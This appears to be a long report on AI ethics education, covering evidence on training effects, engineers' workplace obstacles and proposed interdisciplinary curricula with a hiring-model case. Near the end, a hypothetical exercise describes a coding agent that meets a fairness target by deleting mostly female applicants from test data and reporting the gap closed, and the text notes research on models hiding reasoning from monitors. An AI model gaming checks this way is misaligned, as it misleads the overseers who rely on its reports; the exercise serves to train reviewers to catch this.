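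Few other experiments have used such records. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a trial of animal-welfare pamphlets at a US college, mentions only three earlier randomised trials in this area that measured actual meat consumption outside the laboratory, two of which tested education.

It is unclear what changed the students' behaviour. In an interview with Scientific American, Schwitzgebel guessed that social influence mattered most, because classmates or teaching assistants who mentioned being vegetarian could make it seem normal and achievable. He thought rational argument had the least effect, though his co-authors thought it mattered more. The researcher Nina Strohminger was astonished that a single class could make the difference. She hoped the effect was real but could not rule out an unknown factor. If Schwitzgebel is right about social influence, an engineer's account of delaying a release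 might affect students more than a lecture on moral theory.

Students' lunch choices are also unusually easy to change. Students choose alone, several times a week, often with a vegetarian option on the same menu. The triage engineer may face her decision once, nine days before a release, and the alternative could lose her a promotion. The studies show that a short discussion can affect conduct when acting on it is easy, but a decision that puts someone's career at risk is a much harder test of whether discussion changes conduct.

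### Ethics professors, doctors and scientists

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found no evidence that ethics professors behave better than other professors. They compared the two groups on matters such as donating to charity, answering students' emails, stealing library books and staying in touch with their mothers. If studying ethics reliably improved conduct, the ethicists should have behaved unusually well.

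This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more moral philosophy automatically leads to better conduct. But it doesn't prove that ethics teaching has no effect, because professors may have settled their moral habits as students, or people may copy colleagues who don't study ethics.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013), a draft review, examined two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. Together, the studies suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on students' behavior, but Schwitzgebel considered four studies far too few for a conclusion.

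Medicine has detailed records of what professionals do. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* describes a 2013 study that linked the prescriptions of 8,602 US doctors to whether their medical schools had restricted gifts from drug companies. Researchers could use similar data to evaluate lessons on conflicts of interest. They would have to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the gift rules, because students at schools with strict rules also meet fewer salespeople offering gifts.

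Written rules have limited effect if people don't know them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers asked at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies. Practice also often differed from the policies.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that, in research ethics, even the 2017 analysis by Watts and colleagues did not measure success by real conduct. Retractions of scientific papers could provide a public record of conduct, but they are rare, can take years and sometimes result from honest mistakes. For engineers, researchers could use licensing board decisions, but these would miss the many software developers who have no licence.

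### How AI work differs from investment advice

Financial advisers take an exam closely tied to the rules they will work under. NASAA's *Series 66 Exam Study Guide* (2023), from the association of state and provincial regulators that designs the exam, specifies which version of a model securities law candidates must know. A teacher of AI ethics can also cover laws and professional codes, but most of these were not written as duties for an individual engineer.

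| Condition | US investment advisers | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory exam | Yes | Not for AI work in general; certificates are usually voluntary |
| Written duties to clients | Yes, including a fiduciary duty | Partly, through contracts, laws that mostly bind organisations, and codes that bind only members |
| Public record of individual misconduct | Yes, in BrokerCheck | No general record |
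| Loss of licence | Possible | Only for people who hold a licence in another profession |

Some AI professionals do have all four. A doctor who chooses diagnostic software and a lawyer who advises on its release both had to pass exams and can lose their licences. But their licensing bodies judge them mainly as a doctor and a lawyer, and may have no clear view on what either should have asked about the model's errors.

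AI employers can fire people for misconduct, as finance firms do, but without a public record, the next employer may never find out. The threat of being fired could also discourage ethical conduct if the person most likely to be fired is the one who delays a profitable release.

The finance result is most relevant to AI decisions in which the wrong choice is fairly clear, such as inventing test results, hiding a known failure from a regulator or using personal data after promising not to. Early training could plausibly reduce such misconduct, especially among new staff at a company that doesn't already tolerate it. The result is less helpful for the triage engineer's choice between delaying the release, adding a warning and excluding some patients, because an adviser doesn't have to weigh one group's safety against another's to refrain from stealing.

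AI certificates could provide a similar natural experiment. The outline for the AIGP exam changed in February 2026, so researchers could compare people who passed shortly before and after. But they would have no equivalent of BrokerCheck for looking up those people's later conduct.

Employers could avoid this problem by using their own records. A company with 60 product teams could randomly choose 30 to train first, then check whether each team broke down its model's errors by patient group before its next release. It could also have an independent reviewer count the serious problems each team missed or left out of its release documents.

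## What people at work say they can do

In interviews, engineers who noticed an ethical problem at work say they often couldn't get it fixed. They say managers control the time and money for a fix, and that they risk losing their job or visa if they insist. People whose whole job is AI ethics report similar obstacles. The studies explain well how concerns get blocked, but they can't show how often this happens, because most participants volunteered. None of the studies compares people who had ethics training with people who didn't.

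### Engineers who raised a concern

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers in summer 2022 whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. The researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, programming message boards and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents for about 40 minutes each. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and few of the interviewees had worked for the largest technology companies.

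The researchers chose not to define "ethical". Military uses were the most common concern (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). These counts describe only the people who responded, and engineers who had never had a concern had little reason to respond.

What came of a concern depended a lot on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported an apparent error in software that simulated crane safety. There had recently been several well-known crane accidents, so his company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. Another engineer had to write a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire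 him, and he quit. A third interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. He saw no point in raising this because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

The engineer with the triage software is somewhere between the first two. Her manager may thank her if he sees the error rates as a bug, but if he sees them as an objection to the release date, she may be treated like the engineer with the insurance feature.

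Some engineers succeeded without raising their ethical concerns. A machine learning researcher worried that his project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, would be used for surveillance. He argued that the team was too small for this task and persuaded his managers to switch to an easier one, checking whether two pictures show the same person. Others refused the work, asked for a different project or did the job badly on purpose. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to fire him if he wanted, and management reconsidered. After one resignation the company hired someone else, and after another the client cancelled the project.

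Money made a large difference to what people felt able to do. Savings and having no dependants made it easier to act, and one interviewee could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't find a new one quickly. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but liking a boss also made it harder for some respondents to object.

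Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics education should do less to help people spot problems and more to help them gain the power, often collectively, to fix them. The case for helping people gain power is well supported, but the case for doing less to help them spot problems doesn't follow from the evidence, because the study recruited people who had already noticed one. Engineers who missed a problem because they never looked at the error rates would not be in the sample, however many of them there are.

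A larger survey suggests that misgivings, at least, are common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. IT Brew treats this as ignoring an ethical problem, but some of those developers may think such surveillance is justified.

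### Responsibility in the supply chain

Many AI products combine parts made by different organisations. A university may publish a method, volunteers may turn it into free software, a company may train a model with it, and another firm may adapt the model for a customer. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, 26 of them men, from companies, universities and open-source projects about their responsibility for harm.

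Software developers divide large systems into modules so that they can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus found that engineers often thought their moral responsibility ended at the boundary of their own module. A researcher who had developed a general way to optimise models thought it was no easier to abuse than any other machine learning method. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead who worked closer to the customer, at a firm that made virtual reality products for the defence industry, was relieved that programme managers dealt with users for him.

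These engineers knew that AI could do harm, but they thought preventing it was somebody else's job. They may have been partly right, since nobody who publishes a general method can check every use of it. But this becomes a problem when everyone reasons the same way. The firm that trained the model behind the triage software may expect the triage company to test it on patients. The triage company may think the hospital knows its own patients best, and the hospital may assume the company has done the tests. All three positions sound reasonable, but together they mean nobody has checked how well the software works for patients who arrive with an interpreter.

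People may also lack the information they need. One student building software to detect cancer had never seen the X-ray machine that produced his data, so he couldn't judge the data's limitations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not realise they created one. Some risks appear only when parts from several suppliers are combined. More ethics training would not give an individual engineer the missing facts, though it might prompt her to ask for them.

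Seeing the people affected can change what an engineer does. One interviewee's team had a client who wanted software to track garment workers. She watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to have watched the footage.

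They suggest three options. Companies could keep the division of labour but have each developer add known flaws to a document that is passed on with the model. They could also strengthen the links between firms, for instance by having customers routinely question suppliers about their data. The third and most radical option is to give up general-purpose modules and build each system with the people who will use it. The second option would suit the hospital manager choosing between two diagnostic products, provided she knows which questions to ask.

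### Ethics staff without authority

Some companies employ AI ethics specialists. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and four others who worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people under the tightest restrictions are probably missing.

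Most of the ethics workers found product teams friendly and willing to help, but they lacked the authority to delay a product. Product managers controlled the schedule, and teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would threaten the launch.

Company targets were a second obstacle. Teams had to meet goals for revenue or numbers of users, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in those terms. One intern's job was to find evidence that harm linked to a platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down, but he never saw evidence that strong. The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation, which broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of formal authority. The same intern, for example, had three bosses in three months.

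Some of them coped by changing their vocabulary. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible when a fairer product is also a better one, as it might be for the triage software, but less useful when the right decision is not to build the product.

Engineers who were ready to act sometimes also lacked a standard for what counted as good enough. When one ethics worker recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer in law or company policy, and several interviewees wanted regulation partly because it might provide a standard.

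Without a formal process, people who spoke up took on the risk themselves. A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and to have no protection. Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive uses to a committee, and they mostly approved of this process. But formal review can't help if product teams bypass it. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

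In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. These accounts don't settle who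 is right, and one disputed case can't show how often companies punish people for raising concerns or what training could do about it.

### Students before their first job

Some of the pressure starts before people are hired. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most of the results concern the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important.

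| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

The students may have cared about ethics even though it came last of the six listed considerations. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer, for example, might rule those jobs out first and then choose among the rest by salary. But other evidence suggests that ethical concerns had limited influence. Most respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft (65% according to the paper, though its separate figures for the two countries imply about 70%). Some had applied to a company whose record conflicted with a concern they had expressed. When the survey described that record to them, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply.

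The others gave various justifications. Some wanted the salary and the name on their CV, and some thought every large company did such things. Some also argued that someone else would take the job anyway, or that managers, lawmakers or users were responsible. Canadians more often described being desperate for any job, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. One respondent would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. A course on moral reasoning doesn't do much to relieve that kind of financial pressure. Applying is also only a first step, and a student might still turn down the offer.

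Respondents tended to think their field cared less than they did. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invaded people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the typical view in the field. If they hold this belief at work, they may keep quiet among colleagues who privately agree with them. Some engineers in *It's about power* described this isolation, and finding like-minded colleagues had helped one of them.

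The survey is not evidence that ethics teaching failed, because nearly all the respondents came from universities that required some, which left no untrained group for comparison. Students without any teaching might have cared even less. The sample is also small and made up of volunteers. But the teaching may not have covered this decision. Abdalla and colleagues looked at syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as people with moral responsibilities in their future jobs.

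*Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014), an older study, repeatedly surveyed the same engineering students at four US colleges. Glessmer (2025) puts their number at 326, and EdTech Magazine (2013) reports that they answered once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation. They rated the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social aims such as helping others in need.

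Engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during the degree. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a summary of Cech's article, reports that it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. Students thought their programmes put less weight on ethical and social issues than on technical skills. Cech told NSPE, the US society for professional engineers, that the cause was the values of engineering culture rather than cold-hearted people. She said those values include a belief that technical work should be kept apart from politics and culture.

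Another possible explanation is that young adults may simply become more cynical, as Cech acknowledges in comments quoted by UMBC, a university in Maryland. She replies that engineering degrees would then still be failing to counteract it. That is a fair criticism of the degrees, but the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because removing something harmful from a course is different from adding something to resist a general trend. These students also graduated before the wave of new ethics courses that began around 2017.

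### Does training let employers off?

If managers can overrule engineers, teaching engineers more ethics may put the burden on the people with the least control. The engineer who quit over the insurance feature, for example, did not need a course to recognize what was wrong. Widder and colleagues warn that blaming unimaginative engineers and offering training as the solution can help companies avoid enforceable laws and scrutiny of their business. Ali and colleagues likewise caution against relying on individuals instead of structural reform and collective action.

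*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* offers a reasonable way to divide responsibility, according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. On this basis, the manager who sets the triage software's release date is more responsible than the engineer, but the engineer is still partly responsible because she knows about the error rates and the manager may not.

The main reply is that laws and reporting channels don't work unless people can use them. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) cites earlier research which found that many software compliance problems arise because developers don't know their obligations or are confused about them. A company might have an excellent reporting channel that the triage engineer never uses because she thinks the table shows a statistical oddity. A review committee for sensitive uses depends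 on someone recognising that a use is sensitive. Gogoll and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, accept that people higher up make many decisions, and ask engineers to deliberate only about what they can influence.

I think this reply justifies training alongside other reforms, but not in place of them. The workshop participants also described "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's practices don't match its public claims or audit reports. An organisation could easily list the employees who have completed an ethics module in such a report without changing its practices.

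If product managers control the time and money, a company that trains only its engineers leaves out the people who can approve a delay. Training can also prepare people to act together, which may be safer for engineers who have no licensing board to back a refusal. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examined 150 documented collective actions by technology workers.

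### What the workplace blocks

In Rest's terms, workplaces mainly obstruct motivation and character, the two components that come after judgment in his list. Pay, visas, launch dates and targets give people reasons to put something else ahead of ethical concerns. Those who decide to act anyway need persistence and practical skill, and may find that nobody with authority will listen. The engineer with the insurance feature noticed the problem, worked out a solution, argued for it and gave up his job, but he still failed because he lacked power. Rest's components don't include power because they describe a person, not the person's position.

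Workplaces can also weaken the first two components. An engineer who never sees the data or meets the users is less likely to notice a problem, and one without an agreed standard for fairness will struggle to judge how serious it is. Training might help with both, but so might access to the data and a clear standard.

None of this shows how much difference training makes. People remember their own part in a dispute selectively, and their managers might describe it differently. Some Toronto students credited a course after their work placements, but they can't know what they would have done without it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained people who faced similar problems under similar managers. The University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* describes a project by Cech and a colleague, Finelli, that includes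 interviews with master's students from their second year into their first jobs, and a new course on tactics for dilemmas at work. The project would be even more informative if only some of the people interviewed had taken the course.

Researchers would also need to measure whether engineers report problems, as well as whether the released products change. Suppose all ten engineers in a trained group find and report unequal error rates, compared with three of ten in an untrained group, and managers overrule all thirteen. Researchers who examined only the released products would conclude that training had no effect, even though it more than tripled the number of warnings.

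## What an integrated curriculum would need

In an integrated curriculum, computing, law and social science students would work together on the same cases several times during their degrees, and teachers would grade them on what they decide. None of the five main designs has been tried in this form. Two have results from students, but students from different disciplines didn't work on a problem together in either one. Among the separate parts of such a curriculum, the evidence is fairly good for grading practical work but very thin for teaching people how to report a problem.

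### Five designs

In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) propose a 17-week course built on five ways AI systems fail. In failures of representation, the data give a distorted picture. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned to mark women down from data on mostly male applicants. In failures of specification, the system pursues the wrong goal or learns a misleading shortcut. One model linked asthma to a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients, because doctors had treated those with asthma more aggressively. Failures of generalisation happen in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a self-driving car trained in sunshine has to drive in snow. Failures of interaction happen when users misunderstand a system or trust it too much, and failures of governance come from weak oversight.

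This is a good way to organise a course for several disciplines, because none of the five belongs to a single department. The triage software's errors could be a failure of representation if its training data included few patients with interpreters. They would also be a failure of governance if nobody was required to check error rates by group.

Weuts and colleagues want ethics and law to run through the technical content, but their week-by-week plan doesn't quite do this. It covers technical foundations in weeks 3 to 5, law in weeks 9 and 10, and ethical foundations in weeks 11 and 12. They ask teachers to address justice in every module, which could help a careful team connect the parts, but a team short of time could easily teach them as separate blocks. The plan doesn't specify class hours, and nobody has reported a trial of it.

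The design by Javed and colleagues, which is only a proposal, combines two modules. Teachers from several disciplines would teach a general module on subjects such as philosophy, accountability and inequality, and a specialist would teach the other, on the ethics of the student's own profession. They favour mixed teaching partly because multidisciplinary courses covered all of Bloom's levels in a balanced way in their verb counts. But humanities courses were at least as balanced, accounting for 22% to 29% of the verbs at each level, compared with 20% to 29% for multidisciplinary courses. A better reason for mixing teachers is that they know different things.

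*Integrating Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Syllabus in University* (Awuor, 2026) describes a jointly taught third-year AI course at Kisii University in Kenya. Computing, law and psychology teachers and industry experts rewrote the course so that every technical topic came with an ethical question. When students learned search and optimisation, they asked whom the system was optimising for, and when they learned probability, they considered how a threshold spreads risk across a population. Computing teachers gave the lectures and labs, the others ran workshops and a seminar, and everyone supervised projects.

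About 130 students took the course in 2024. The share who said they were familiar with AI ethics rose from 44% to 98%, but only 55% said they could apply it in a project. Consistent with this, about 45% of the 26 group projects did not adequately show an understanding of principles such as fairness and accountability. Awuor blames the marking scheme, which gave the project 10% of the grade and the final exam 70%. Most of the five-person groups also relied on one or two strong programmers.

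The course had no comparison group, and some of the published details are inconsistent or implausible. The parts of the grade come to 110%, and the stated total of 103 contact hours would require a 16-hour day of project presentations. The team found the syllabus too broad for one semester, and the law and psychology teachers needed to learn some AI before they could give useful feedback. Although teachers from different disciplines taught the course jointly, all the students were from computing.

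*Enhancing University Curricula with Integrated AI Ethics Education* (Deb, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes AI ethics modules of one to three weeks that were added to seven courses, from art to chemistry. The modules included case studies and exercises using language models and image generators. According to Winston-Salem State University's *WSSU receives grant to teach students how to use artificial intelligence responsibly* (2024), more than 200 students took part, and the seven teachers received training and an award for adapting their courses. In surveys, students reported significantly more confidence in discussing AI ethics, applying principles and reasoning. This design reaches future buyers and users of AI, whom most courses neglect. But the art and chemistry students still learned separately, and confidence is a weak outcome measure.

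The largest design is a seven-semester bachelor's degree in AI and engineering that five universities run together. Schleiss, Manukjan and colleagues (2025) evaluated its plan in *Designing an Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Engineering*. The degree includes one module named for ethics, AI Reflection and Ethics, which takes 150 hours of work, or 2.4% of the degree. None of the core modules is named for law.

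Schleiss and colleagues asked 19 teachers and industry experts to rate how well the modules would produce the intended skills. Teachers who had helped design the degree gave an average rating of 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.17 from teachers who hadn't. A university should therefore be careful about letting designers judge their own curriculum. Eleven participants saw integrating subjects as a risk. One industry expert feared that students would have to work out for themselves how measurement technology relates to machine learning.

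| Design | Content | Teachers | Hours | Assessment | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course on five kinds of failure | Technology, law, ethics and a project | Team from several disciplines | 17 weeks; no hours set | Presentations, self and peer assessment, stakeholder feedback | No |
| Hybrid modules | General ethics, then the ethics of one profession | Mixed team, then a specialist | Not set | Not set | No |
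| Kisii AI course | An ethical question with each technical topic | Computing, law, psychology and industry | 87, plus a presentation day | Mostly an exam; project worth 10% | Yes, about 130 students |
| Modules in seven courses | AI ethics for each subject | Each course's own teacher | One to three weeks | Student surveys | Yes, over 200 students |
| AI and engineering degree | Engineering and AI, with one ethics module | Staff of five universities | 150 for the ethics module | Experts rated the plan | No student results |

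### Does embedding work best?

Weuts and colleagues state that ethics is "most effective when embedded within technical courses, rather than taught in isolation", but the sources they cite don't establish this. For the main claim, they rely on a 2022 conference paper by Wilton and others, *Where is the AI? AI literacy for educators*. Its title suggests that it is about teachers' knowledge of AI, so it is unlikely to compare embedded and standalone ethics teaching.

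They also cite Javed and colleagues for the claim that embedding makes ethics more relevant and practical. But Javed and colleagues studied syllabuses, which can't show what students learned, and their own proposal includes a general ethics module as well as the specialised one.

Weuts and colleagues make a related claim, that ethics teaching should combine technical, ethical and social content instead of using separate courses, and cite Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. That paper is about building morality into machines, not how universities teach people. In that paper, "hybrid" means combining explicit moral rules with learning from experience.

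Weuts and colleagues also cite Toronto's research for the narrower claim that embedding makes ethics more engaging, which it supports better. They acknowledge that the field lacks robust evidence on which teaching methods work. Hillis and colleagues found no direct comparison of embedded and standalone teaching in AI ethics, and the most successful programmes in the pooled studies of science ethics were separate seminars. The best argument for embedding is that it reaches engineers who would never choose an ethics course. That is a good reason to embed some of the teaching, but it doesn't show that those engineers learn more.

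### Shared cases and law

The evidence for shared cases is weak and mostly indirect. Interviews with engineers showed that problems can go unaddressed when no specialist takes them on, but no study shows that learning together prevents this. Katsarov and colleagues at least found no advantage in keeping the disciplines apart. If specialists can stick to their own fields as long as they know when to call on each other, students mainly need to practise that handover. A shared case should therefore give each discipline information that the others lack. Otherwise the most confident student can do all the work, much as the strongest programmers did at Kisii.

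The exam for US investment advisers provides better evidence for including law and governance, although advisers' duties are clearer than those in most AI work. Law can fit into a computing course. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) describes one with a technical assignment on AI regulation. Its designers evaluated it by surveying students' attitudes before and after.

Teachers should spend most of the time on questions that will outlast a particular law, such as who has to approve a system, and what the company must be able to prove and to whom. Comparing countries' laws also helps. Weuts and colleagues explain that China's privacy law requires separate consent only for higher-risk uses, such as sharing data with third parties, and gives more weight to economic and security interests than EU law does. Engineers who know this are less likely to assume that a product approved in one country is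 ready for another.

### Repeated practice, graded

At Toronto, students' scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module. This is moderate evidence that spreading the teaching out helps maintain interest and confidence, but nobody has shown that skill follows the same pattern. A cautious designer would repeat the method but change the kind of failure each time, so that students don't learn to look only for unequal error rates.

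The evidence for practice on realistic systems is also moderate. In the pooled studies, successful programmes had participants work through realistic cases, and most of the machine learning engineers who received written advice on correcting bias failed to use it. The systems should also be untidy. An industry expert told Schleiss and colleagues that university exercises usually come with usable data, while at work it is often unclear how to get the data. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, by Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, describes a pilot that puts case studies, projects and discussions into a graduate machine learning course, so teachers can add such practice without creating a new degree.

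Performance-based assessment has the strongest support, because asking students how familiar they are with the subject has given misleading results. If Kisii had relied on that question alone, its AI ethics course would have looked like a near-total success, but the students' projects revealed problems that the questionnaire could not. The assessed task also has to carry enough marks to be worth a student's time. I would make it at least half the grade and mark part of it individually so that nobody can rely on a stronger teammate.

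### Reporting, follow-up and pay

Students also need to learn how to report a problem, including who can stop a release, which outside bodies accept reports, what protection the law offers and which information they may not share. Then they should practise making a report and having it refused. Interviews with people who saw a problem and could not get it fixed are good evidence that this training is needed. They are weak evidence that it would work, because managers can overrule a well-written report as easily as a bad one, and teachers should tell students so.

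A university needs to follow up with students after graduation to know whether the rest of the curriculum worked. Almost no evaluation of AI ethics teaching has followed students into work. Before students leave, the university should ask them for a lasting email address and permission to contact them. It should put the same follow-up questions to graduates who did not take the curriculum, and publish the response rate.

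Finally, someone has to pay for joint teaching. The projects at Kisii, Winston-Salem and Northeastern all started with money from the Mozilla Foundation or a grant scheme it runs with other funders. Winston-Salem's announcement of its grant lists 15 awards totalling $2,225,000, an average of about $148,000. These projects show that teachers from different departments will work together when they are funded. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a grant runs out, although Northeastern did create permanent posts.

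### A hiring model as a shared case

Suppose a retailer wants to use a model to choose which job applicants to interview. The model predicts whether an applicant would stay for at least a year, based on records of past employees. Among recent applicants, it would select 180 of the 600 men (30%) and 80 of the 400 women (20%). The retailer wants a recommendation in two weeks.

Students work in teams of four, with two from computing and one each from law and social science. Each discipline starts with its own file.

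The computing students get the data and the model, and find that the model marks people down for gaps in employment. If they remove that information and keep the number of invitations at 260, the model invites 162 men (27%) and 98 women (24.5%), and its measured accuracy falls from 74% to 72%. They should also notice that both accuracy figures are flawed, because the retailer knows how long people stayed only if it hired them. The data therefore can't show how accurate the model is for the kind of applicant the retailer used to reject.

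The law student gets the relevant legislation, the contract with the model's supplier and a description of how the retailer plans to use the scores. The student must work out whether the difference between men and women could be unlawful, what the retailer would have to show to justify it, and who is responsible if the supplier's documents are wrong. In the EU, the student would also check whether the system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which would impose requirements for data, documentation and human oversight.

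The social science student gets interviews with applicants and recruiters. Several women had stayed in their previous jobs for years before leaving work to care for relatives. The recruiters say they will check the model's choices, but one admits nobody will have time to read the other 740 applications. The student has to explain what an employment gap means in these people's lives and how recruiters will probably use the scores. The student could also reasonably ask whether staying for a year is a good measure of an employee.

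No single file contains enough information to decide what to do with the model. The law student doesn't know that a slightly less accurate model would nearly close the gap, and the computing students don't know that the promised human check will rarely happen. After two sessions on their own files, the team members meet, explain what they found and question each other. They then write a one-page recommendation to use the model, change it, delay it or reject it. Anyone who disagrees adds a paragraph explaining why.

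There is no single correct answer. One team could recommend a three-month trial of the model without employment gaps as an input, in which the retailer also interviews some applicants the model ranked low, to find out whether those rankings were wrong. Another could reject the model because the retailer won't pay for proper human checks. A team that recommends using the model unchanged would need a very good argument.

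The teacher then replies as the retailer's head of recruitment, who rejects the recommendation because the launch date is fixed. Each student writes a short answer saying whether to take the matter further and, if so, to whom and with what evidence. Two teachers from different departments mark the team's page using this rubric.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the problem | Reports only overall accuracy | Reports the difference between men and women | Also explains its likely cause and the missing evidence on rejected applicants |
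| Applies the law | Names a law or ignores the subject | Applies a relevant duty to this model | Also explains what the retailer would have to show and what is uncertain |
| Justifies the decision | Gives no real reasons | Compares at least two options | Also weighs who gains and loses, and names evidence that would change the decision |
| Plans the next step | Names nobody who can act | Names a person with authority and a date | Also explains what to do after a refusal |

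Six months later, each student takes a 90-minute test alone, on a case that looks different. A housing association has a model that ranks repairs by urgency, and the student must advise whether to launch it. The instructions do not mention ethics. The model treats the number of complaints as a sign of urgency, so tenants who rarely complain wait longer. It also uses information that tenants gave for another purpose. Two harmless oddities in the file keep students from doing well by objecting to everything. Teachers mark the test with an adapted version of the same rubric.

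### Supervising AI agents

Much of an engineer's work now consists of telling AI agents what to do and checking the results. AI companies, including Anthropic, say their models now write much of their code. An engineer's ethical choices are therefore increasingly about how to word an instruction, which permissions to give an agent and how closely to review its work. A curriculum in which students write all their own code would leave out many of these choices.

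The hiring case can include an exercise on reviewing a coding agent's work. In the scenario, an engineer has told the agent to reduce the difference between men's and women's invitation rates without lowering accuracy. The agent returns 1,400 changed lines of code and reports that the difference is now two percentage points. Students have 40 minutes to decide whether to accept the change, which is not enough time to read it all carefully.

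The agent has removed 130 applicants with incomplete employment dates from the test data. Of these, 120 are women, and the model would have invited none of the 130 to interview. The invitation rates are now 28.6% for women (80 of 280) and 30.5% for men (180 of 590). The agent's report is accurate, but removing these applicants doesn't increase the number of women who will get an interview.

Students who first check whether the agent changed the data or the tests will find the problem quickly. They then rewrite the instruction, perhaps to forbid changes to the test data, require a list of every deleted record, and tell the agent to stop and ask if it can't meet both aims. The law student works out who should have approved the agent's access to applicants' records, and the social science student considers why a busy reviewer might believe the report. Teachers should score false alarms as well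 as missed problems, since a reviewer who rejects every change is of little use.

Students should learn to compare what an agent reports with what it changed, because reading its explanation of its reasoning may not be enough. Weuts and colleagues describe research in which monitoring a model's reasoning exposed misbehaviour that was not apparent from its final output, but the researchers also warned that relying on this monitoring too heavily may lead models to hide their reasoning.

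None of the five designs provides evidence that exercises like this make people better supervisors. Kisii's students discussed when a person should override an AI system, which is different from finding a bad change under time pressure. This requirement is based on how the work is changing, and its benefit still needs testing.

### Staff hours for 200 students

The full version could start with eight hours of introductory classes in the first year, in which lawyers learn what an error rate is and engineers learn how to read a legal duty. Students would then work on a 12-hour joint case in the second year and another, including the agent exercise, early in the third. They would take a test six months after each case.

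The estimate below assumes 100 computing, 50 law and 50 social science students, split into five classes of 40 and into 50 teams of four. It also assumes that two teachers from different departments run each joint session, and that each teacher prepares for half an hour per hour of class.

| Work | How the hours arise | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory classes | 8 hours × 5 classes | 40 |
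| Two joint cases | 24 hours × 5 classes × 2 teachers | 240 |
| Preparation | Half of the 280 hours in class | 140 |
| Marking team recommendations | 100 pages × 2 markers × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Marking individual answers | 400 answers × 10 minutes | 67 |
| Marking the later tests | 400 tests × 20 minutes | 133 |
| Coordination and teacher training | 80 hours + 60 hours | 140 |
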